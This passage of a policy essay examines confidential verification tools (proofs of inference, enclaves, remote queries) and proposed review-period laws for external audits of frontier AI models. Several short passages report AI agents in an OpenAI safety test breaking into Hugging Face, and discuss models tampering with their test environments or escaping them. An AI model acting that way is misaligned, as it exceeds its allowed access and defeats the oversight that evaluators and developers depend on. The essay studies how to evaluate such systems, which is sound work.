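A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer without requiring anyone to trust the hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. When the model answers a prompt, the developer's computers also produce a proof that the answer follows from those exact weights. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about them. The developer still sees the prompt, so the proof does not keep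 the evaluator's test questions secret.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. Its proofs are mainly meant to assure customers that no one, such as a routing service trying to save money, has swapped the model they asked for. Anthropic adds that such proofs could help check whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. They are most useful for an audit because the tested model and the released model can share one cryptographic commitment. The developer could then prove, without showing anyone the weights, that customers receive the model the evaluator tested.

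Proofs have become far faster to produce, but they are still slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. FlashProve handles Llama 4, an open model with about 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are used for each token. *Maverick* (2026), which proposes a less demanding kind of check, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, plus about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the total overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model takes.

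Solberg (2026) reports a lower overhead of 41 to 50 times for Sable, which proves every token of an answer, whereas FlashProve checks one by default. On a single chip, Sable proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. A developer that wants to keep its weights secret would need FlashProve's slower method or something like it.

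Both systems also require a slightly altered model. A proof works with whole numbers, while AI chips calculate with rounded decimals whose last digits can vary from run to run. Solberg therefore rewrote the model in whole numbers. The rewritten model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A related pair of models scored within 1.7 points of each other on two standard exams. A developer would also have to give customers the altered version, because otherwise the proof would not apply to the model they use.

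An evaluator could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Suppose a developer secretly used a tamer model to answer 5% of the test prompts. If the evaluator picked 100 answers at random after receiving them all, and each proof covered a whole answer, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be above 99%. At Sable's rate, proving 1% of the answers would increase the total computation by roughly half. The developer could also produce the proofs after the launch, because a commitment made beforehand prevents it from changing the model later.

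Proofs therefore need not lengthen an audit, but they don't obviously shorten one either. No evaluator has complained of losing days to doubts about whether it had the right model. Proofs would save time only if they let testing begin earlier.

### Asking questions of data nobody shows

A remote-query system lets an outsider study private records without receiving them. The owner makes a mock version with the same structure but invented contents. The outsider writes code that works on the mock version and submits the code to the owner. If the owner approves, the code runs on the real records on the owner's computers, and the outsider receives only the answer. OpenMined's PySyft works this way, and the enclave trials used it to handle the approvals.

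The system protects the owner's records and the privacy of anyone they describe, but the owner sees the researchers' question when reading their code before approving it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers used OpenMined's software to study data on which videos Dailymotion, a French video platform, showed its users. Similar projects at Twitter and LinkedIn followed the same approach. NIST is also working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that use PySyft, and plans to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

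Remote queries could let an evaluator learn from a company's internal logs how often staff switched off a monitor, for example, without reading anyone's messages. Apollo Research could use a system like this at OpenAI, where it needs confirmation or independent evidence before it can publish what an employee says. The method would help less with a question like Anthropic's pace of research, where the company let METR read the evidence but kept much of it from the public.

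Remote queries save time at one stage, when the evaluator connects its test software to the model. With a mock model, the evaluator can write and debug that software while the developer is still building the real one. But the mock model needs no cryptography, so any developer could supply it weeks ahead.

### An invented 30-day audit

The following figures are invented to show how the stages of an audit add up if tools shorten the two stages that involve the most bargaining over secrets.

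| Stage | Days without tools | Days with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and security set-up | 5 | 1 |
| Connecting the test software | 4 | 4 |
| Elicitation and test runs | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis | 4 | 4 |
| Company review of the report | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **24** |

The tools save six days, a fifth of the total. For the hypothetical developer that loses $4 million for each day of delay, this cuts the cost of waiting from $120 million to $96 million if every day of the audit delays release. The tools also remove its expected leak loss of $20 million, so it would accept the audit for a benefit of $96 million instead of $140 million. The time saved is worth $24 million to this developer, slightly more than the protection of its secrets, and the remaining cost is all from delay.

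Even this estimate of the time saved is generous. A standing contract, or assessments at regular intervals, would also cut the set-up to about a day, and companies that work with METR or UK AISI on successive launches probably have most of the terms in place. The estimate also assumes that company review is shorter because there is less to redact when only agreed results leave an enclave. But OpenAI's communications staff also had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, and an enclave would not speed up that approval.

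The stages that the tools shorten are also the easiest to overlap with other work. The two sides can finish the contract and the connection while the model is still training. The company can review the report's wording after the launch, as long as the evaluator has already warned it about anything dangerous. That leaves 12 days of testing followed by 4 of analysis, or 16 days in total, with or without the tools.

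Slower test runs could reduce the time saved. If chip speed limits the pace of testing, a 3% loss of output adds about nine hours to the 12 days. A loss of 30–40%, which Asad and Grunseid found with standard software, adds five to eight days and cancels most or all of the saving. In practice, people often limit the pace instead, and the developer could also assign more chips, so nine hours is a better guess for a well-prepared evaluation.

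### Does secrecy make access late?

These calculations treat the audit's start date as fixed. Someone who thinks secrecy is the obstacle could object that evaluators get few days because developers share their models late, and that developers share them late to keep early models secret.

A developer has good reasons to guard an early checkpoint more closely than a finished model. A leaked checkpoint would show a rival what is coming and how well it works, in time for the rival to adjust its own launch. It may also lack the safety training that makes a released model refuse dangerous requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that the cost of training gives developers a large incentive to keep weights private, perhaps even from some of their own staff. Much of this secrecy loses its value in the last days before a launch, because the public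 is about to use the model anyway. A developer worried about leaks might therefore wait until then to call in the evaluators.

If so, secrecy is the underlying problem even when an audit's obstacle appears to be time. The decision rule treats time and secrecy as separate terms, but fear of a leak would increase the number of serial days. A company's complaint about a three-week delay would be sincere, but the solution would be better protection for its checkpoints.

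Confidential verification tools could in principle supply that protection. The developer would load an early checkpoint into an enclave, where the evaluator could test it but not copy it. At launch, the developer would use a fingerprint or a proof to show that the released model was the tested one, or was derived from it in a known way. If this let the evaluator begin the 24-day audit 20 days before the model was ready, only four days of the audit would remain after that point, and the hypothetical developer's delay cost would fall from $96 million to $16 million. Moving the start date would save over three times as much as shortening the set-up and the company review.

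The past two years partly support this argument. METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI became deeper and less tied to launches after the companies had agreed to detailed confidentiality terms, but those terms were ordinary contracts that didn't involve secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs. Developers had already shared unfinished versions of models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 with evaluators they trusted, though often only shortly before release.

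Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to test whether a working enclave gets evaluators earlier access to an unreleased model when the developer has no launch deadline. The Gemini trial used an enclave, but its model was already on sale.

### What an early start can't replace

Confidential verification tools do not show how closely an early checkpoint must resemble the final model for its test results to apply to that model. A fingerprint changes completely if the developer alters a single weight, so it can establish that two models are identical but not that they are similar. The method of Schnabl and colleagues offers a little more, since an enclave could certify that the final model is the tested checkpoint plus a specified stage of further training. This would prove where the model came from, but the evaluator would still have to find out what the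 extra training did.

Some test results probably hold up better than others as training continues. If a checkpoint can explain how to make a nerve agent, later training is unlikely to remove that knowledge, so an early test can give a useful warning. A test that finds no dangerous abilities is less reliable, because the model may gain them in the remaining weeks. Results from tests of safeguards are the most likely to become outdated, because developers often add or adjust filters last. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a summary of AVERI's proposals, notes that even a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, may change the risks after an audit.

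Starting early with tools also suits some kinds of testing better than others. An enclave works best with a fixed list of prompts and an agreed way of scoring the answers. Skilled testers instead read each answer before deciding what to try next. If both sides have approved a general program for asking questions, testers can use new prompts without further approval, but new software needs its own approval. If each approval takes 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, ten changes in a day would take more than four and a half hours. The two sides could approve a broader set of functions in advance, but this would weaken protection.

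AI agents are also harder to test in an enclave. An agent that hunts for flaws in a company network needs a network to work on, but an enclave's safety depends on cutting its software off from the outside, so the evaluator would have to build the whole simulated network inside. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could have one advantage here, which is that it could halt at once if a model tampered with its own test environment. Evaluators might welcome that after the Hugging Face break-in, but it is a proposal for future work, and the Gemini trial involved only prompts and answers.

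The human side of testing is also hard to speed up, in this case because it depends on close contact between the company and the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company and the two institutes were in touch daily and held frequent technical discussions during critical phases of government testing. These conversations help testers understand a model's defences and help the company understand an attack. A system that minimizes what the two sides share would reduce some risks of exposure but might well slow them down.

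Repairing a model still takes days, however early testing starts. Enclaves could speed up the retest by hiding the evaluator's prompts from the developer, which then can't train its model to pass them. The evaluator can run the same test after each repair and trust the new score without writing new questions. Protecting the evaluator's secrets is the clearest way that secrecy saves time.

Confidential verification tools work only for tests that the developer doesn't need to see. To fix a jailbreak, OpenAI's engineers have to know what it was. Once UK AISI had shown them an attack on GPT-5.6 Sol, rerunning it could confirm only that they had blocked that attack. The institute had to invent a new attack to learn whether the fix worked against others.

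## Fixed review periods and other designs

Confidential verification tools might shorten a developer's audit by a few days, but a law can determine whether its rivals have to wait as well. A government that sets a review period must choose how long it lasts, what starts the clock, what happens if time runs out, and which companies it binds. It must also choose between a minimum, which protects the evaluator's time, and a maximum, which protects the developer's launch date. Executive Order 14409 sets a 30-day maximum and no minimum.

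### European and state rules

The best-known minimum comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones. This is the time evaluators should have for their work, not a period counted back from the launch date, so a developer that starts early enough can comply without delaying the launch.

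The chapter also commits signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators unless they can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Since only a handful of organisations can do this work, a developer could sometimes claim that no evaluator was available.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to demand access to a model or recall it began only a year later. All the recorded access windows fall before that second date, and most are shorter than 20 business days, although OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. Their own staff may have tested for longer, but the 20-day figure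 did not by itself lead to four weeks of access for outside testers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, but sets no waiting period. A large developer must also describe how much outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so and still release the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety policies and incident reports and has no waiting period.

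These state laws hardly delay developers, because staff can write the report while other work goes on, but they also don't protect evaluators' time. A legislature could at least require each report to state how many days outside evaluators had access to the model. This would delay nobody and would fill many of the gaps in the public record.

### Federal bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft includes a voluntary federal testing programme and a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A group of House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the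 Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI thought that Congress should not pass it as written, but that a version with a narrower ban on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It has no waiting period before release, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys the model, and large developers would also undergo a yearly outside audit. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to keep a licensed outside verifier, who could see unredacted records at any time.

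If the verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless a new finding supported continuing it. These time limits would apply only after a finding of danger, so they would not delay a developer with a safe model.

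Congress had three serious bills by early December, none of them law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and transparency.

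Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

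In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the outline's one Republican sponsor, argues that developers should have to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Evaluators already working on site could check that work as it is done and would have less need for a separate review period before launch.

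### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Two of the companies that such laws would bind published their own designs in June. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring CAISI, once it has the staff and skills, to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes but could not block a launch. Congress would set a deadline for the evaluation, though OpenAI does not specify how long it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

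Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) does not set a fixed number of days for review. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it with access to the unredacted text and the developer's most capable models. One of the enforcement options Anthropic offers lawmakers would make it a violation to give the evaluator too little time or access. An agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem.

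In October, Anthropic's ideas reappeared in a draft bill that narrowed the grounds for stopping a release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays Politico's account of the confidential text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and a federal judge would have to agree. It could no longer block a release because an evaluator had been given too few days. None of the hacking incidents that AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused harm on that scale.

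| Rule or proposal | Period before release | If time runs out | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At least 20 business days of testing for most evaluations | Developer may launch; the Commission can act afterwards | Signatories' models with systemic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | No clock | Developers of the largest models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, ending at release to trusted partners | Developer may launch | Companies that volunteer |
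| FRONTIER Act, July version | None, but emergency orders of 45 and 90 days | The order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding | Models above 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for richer companies |
| MONITOR Act | Release waits for approval | Release waits for approval | Advanced models |
| OpenAI's proposal | Set by Congress | Developer may launch | The most capable models |
| Anthropic's framework | None; risk reports every six months | Too little time for the evaluator can count as a violation | Models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with large AI revenue or research spending |

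Both companies offer outsiders a close look at their models but limit how long, or on what grounds, anyone else can delay a launch, as we would expect if the obstacle were time. But a company that simply disliked regulation would ask for similar limits. Secrecy is also still part of the proposals, since Anthropic would forbid evaluators to disclose a model's architecture, cost or size.

An emergency power also costs a developer much less than a routine review. If the hypothetical developer that loses $4 million for each day its launch slips sees a 1% chance of a 45-day emergency order, its expected loss is $1.8 million. A 30-day review that it was certain to face and its rivals escaped would cost it $120 million. A developer in a race could therefore support a government power to shut down its model and still oppose a short review of every launch.

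### The case for a fixed period

A fixed minimum review period imposes the same minimum wait on every developer it covers. In the worked example, this reduced the cost of a 30-day review from $120 million to about $500,000. Setting the period by statute also avoids the antitrust risk that companies would run if they agreed on the wait among themselves.

Developers will all observe the wait only if breaking the rule costs them more than it saves. The July FRONTIER Act has an ordinary penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Congress attached the same penalty to a 30-day wait, the hypothetical developer could launch at once, pay $30 million and avoid a $120 million loss. The bill's penalty for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, would be enough to deter it. Real companies would also consider lawsuits and government contracts, so a smaller fine might deter most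 of them.

A minimum review period also protects evaluators from short deadlines like the three working days UK AISI had for Claude Opus 4.6. Regulators can easily check whether evaluators got the required number of days, whereas under Anthropic's approach an agency would have to judge case by case, usually after the fact, whether the time had been sufficient.

However, a developer that must grant 20 business days can still restrict the evaluator's work in other ways, such as by setting a low usage cap. A rule about time therefore needs to be paired with one about access. Anthropic's wording is better than a fixed number of days in this respect because it covers both.

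Finally, a fixed period lets companies plan. In an August 2026 letter, senators asked for a predictable process set out in law, so that American companies and their customers would understand the rules (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). Predictability can also shorten the delay, because a developer that knows the review will begin 30 days before launch can schedule its last safety training, documentation and customer trials for the same weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, when officials intervened in the release of both companies' models without a published timetable.

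### Small updates and uncovered rivals

A fixed review period is the same length no matter how dangerous the model is. A one-month review would delay a slightly better version of an old model as long as a model that works in a new way. At OpenAI's recent pace of a release every 26 days, most of the waiting would be for small improvements.

The proposals exempt minor updates. OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. Anthropic would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors, or when the developer weakens the safeguards. The July FRONTIER Act would give the new regulator 180 days to write criteria for a "substantial" modification.

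An exemption encourages developers to release one large advance as several small ones. Suppose the law requires a full review when a model's score on some dangerous ability rises by 10 points, and a developer makes four releases that each add 6 points. If the regulator compares each model with the one just before it, none gets a full review. If it compares each with the last fully reviewed version, the second and fourth do.

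This solution depends on having a score to compare. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal of the same title, points out that no accepted measure exists for loss of control over a model or for AI systems that speed up their own development, two of the risks OpenAI wants CAISI to assess.

A fixed review period imposes a shared wait only on the developers the rule covers. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold by computing power, at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold Anthropic proposed. A company that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model below either threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that lawmakers may then need a threshold based on what models can do.

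The EU spreads the burden more evenly in its own market, since the AI Act applies to any company that places a model there, including Chinese ones. But a developer can launch elsewhere first and leave European customers waiting. The American framework excludes open models, and some of the duties in OpenAI's proposal would hardly work for them. As Khan notes, a developer cannot observe incidents once anyone can download the weights, so it has little to report.

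OpenAI suggests that federal agencies use a frontier system only if it has been through a recognised safety evaluation, wherever it was developed. This would not slow a rival that the audit rules don't cover, but it would let a developer that waits for an audit sell to federal agencies when the rival could not. In the decision rule, this raises the benefit of an audit without changing the delay cost. The effect would probably be small for most developers, because most customers are not federal agencies.

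### When the clock runs out

Drug reviewers tend to rush their decisions as a deadline approaches, and AI evaluators would face the same pressure. The consequences depend on what the law allows when a reviewer misses the deadline. OpenAI's proposal would let the developer launch, while a rule that requires approval, like MONITOR's, would make the developer wait unless the law provides otherwise. Khan prefers a time-limited extension.

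The choice matters most when the reviewer is overloaded. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If all of them released models as often as OpenAI, they would submit about 70 a year. A team that spends 30 days on each model can review 12 a year, so three teams could handle 36, or about half. (These staffing figures are invented, and the other developers may well release less often.)

If permission were automatic when the review period ended, about 34 models a year would launch before CAISI had finished with them, and reviews would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Khan argues that whether OpenAI's proposal is sound depends on this default, because a model would ship whenever the regulator was too busy to finish. If developers had to wait instead, the backlog after one year would be 34 models, and the next company in line would wait about 11 months. Neither outcome is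 acceptable for long. If only one release in three needed a full review, the three teams would have 23 reviews a year, which they could manage.

An extension works for an occasional hard case but not for a permanent shortage of reviewers. It also brings back the problem that a common period was meant to solve, because rivals can sell while one developer waits. Ten extra days would therefore cost the hypothetical developer the full $40 million. A developer afraid of falling behind has good reason to prefer OpenAI's default, even if it doesn't object to the review itself.

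More money could reduce the shortage, though perhaps slowly. Khan reads the Great American AI Act draft as implying about $100 million a year for CAISI, but thinks experts, whom the industry pays far more, and secure computers for classified work will be harder to get than funding. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* similarly criticizes the July bill for saying little about the office that would run the licensing system for outside verifiers and the emergency powers it would create.

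Khan suggests that because there are so few developers, the government could do the assessments itself rather than build a private industry of certified assessors. That might be quicker, and the assessors would not depend on the companies for their fees. But until someone hires enough reviewers, a 30-day period could consist of 20 days of waiting for a free team and 10 days of testing. Developers would then face the full delay for a third of the benefit.

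### Staged release

A fixed wait also delays the use of a new model for defence. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, software makers can't use it to repair their own products until it is released. A staged release reduces this drawback by giving the model to a small group first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview for 63 days before releasing a safeguarded version, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 for 13 days.

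The GPT-5.6 case gives some idea of the delay involved. In a message reproduced by the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day. This makes it more likely that the government's request delayed the release to most customers by the full 13 days, though OpenAI had also reportedly planned two more weeks of human testing.

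Giving a few customers early access recovers only the profit from those customers. If OpenAI's 20 or so partners had accounted for 10% of the hypothetical developer's profit, a 13-day preview would have cost it $46.8 million, compared with $52 million for a complete halt. The larger benefits are that the developer can say it launched first, learn how the model behaves in real use, and keep using it in its own research, although a staged release does not make rivals wait.

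The delay also depends on whether the review comes before the first stage of release, as it does under Executive Order 14409, or during it. Suppose a model is ready on 1 September, the review takes the full 30 days, and the developer plans a two-week preview. If the review comes first, partners get the model on 1 October and the public gets it on 15 October. If the review runs during the preview, partners get the model on 1 September and the public gets it on 1 October.

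That would shorten the public's wait by 14 days and the partners' by 30, but the partners would be using a model that no outside evaluator had finished testing. This may be a reasonable risk for a software company searching its own code for flaws. CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, so the arrangement is workable.

A staged release also requires someone to choose the partners. When the government chooses them, the release comes close to needing a licence, and the Center for American Progress argues that the GPT-5.6 preview formalised government approval for releasing frontier models. The choice can exclude foreign defenders, as it did when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

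### Assessments on a calendar

Periodic assessments do not delay releases, because no launch depends on them. The clearest trial so far is METR's month-long pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. With no release date to meet, the companies had no reason to hurry METR, and METR could examine how each company monitored its models as well as the models themselves. The companies had to commit staff time and reveal some of their internal practices.

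The drawback of fixed review periods is that companies keep releasing models between assessments. With a report every six months and a release every 26 days, a company would release about seven models per report. Anthropic's proposal partly covers these releases with system cards, but developers write those themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that reports may have to be more frequent if AI progress accelerates.

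Findings can also arrive late. METR published its criticism of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. A periodic review can correct a company's reasoning in time for the next model, but it is poorly suited to stopping the current one. The verifier in the July FRONTIER Act could do that better, because it would have year-round access and could send an urgent warning within 72 hours.

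Another weakness of voluntary assessments is that a developer with something to hide could drop out, as a company could leave METR's pilot without the public knowing. The White House has begun to press for more regular scrutiny. According to Hashim and colleagues, its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor doesn't delay a launch, which may be why the task force could set a deadline only a few weeks away.

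### Testing during training

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues for outside testing during training, and his argument has gained supporters since the summer's incidents. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to require independent examination of models before companies deploy them externally or internally. OpenAI concedes in its own proposal that evaluations triggered by a release may not show governments enough about how abilities develop, and it calls for periodic assessments that cover internal use.

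Evaluators who test during training add almost no delay if they only observe, testing checkpoints and reading monitoring records while the company continues its work. METR's agreement with OpenAI works like this. The evaluators may find a problem early, when it is easier to fix, and they already know the model when the final version is ready. They still have to do some testing before launch to check what changed in the last weeks.

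If the company must wait for the evaluators' permission before using the model itself, the review delays research rather than sales. Gan's model of three racing labs gives an upper limit on the resulting loss. A lab that was the only one to halt its research for a month would lose roughly 1% of what it stands to gain if the halt came at the start of the race, and 2.6% if it came at the end. In that model, the lab would lose nothing from a review that delayed only sales.

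Developers would therefore probably resist a wait before internal use more strongly as AI takes over more of their research, even if every rival were under the same rule. They would also find it hard to know whether rivals were obeying, because an early product launch is public but only insiders can see that a company's engineers are using an unreviewed model. A common wait before internal use would need evaluators or inspectors at every covered developer, with access to records of which models the staff run.

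Internal use would also be hard to define. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in one of OpenAI's own safety tests, so a rule that exempted testing would not have stopped them. But if the rule covered testing, a company would have to wait for outsiders before it could find out how dangerous its model was, unless the outsiders ran those first tests themselves in an environment the model could not escape.
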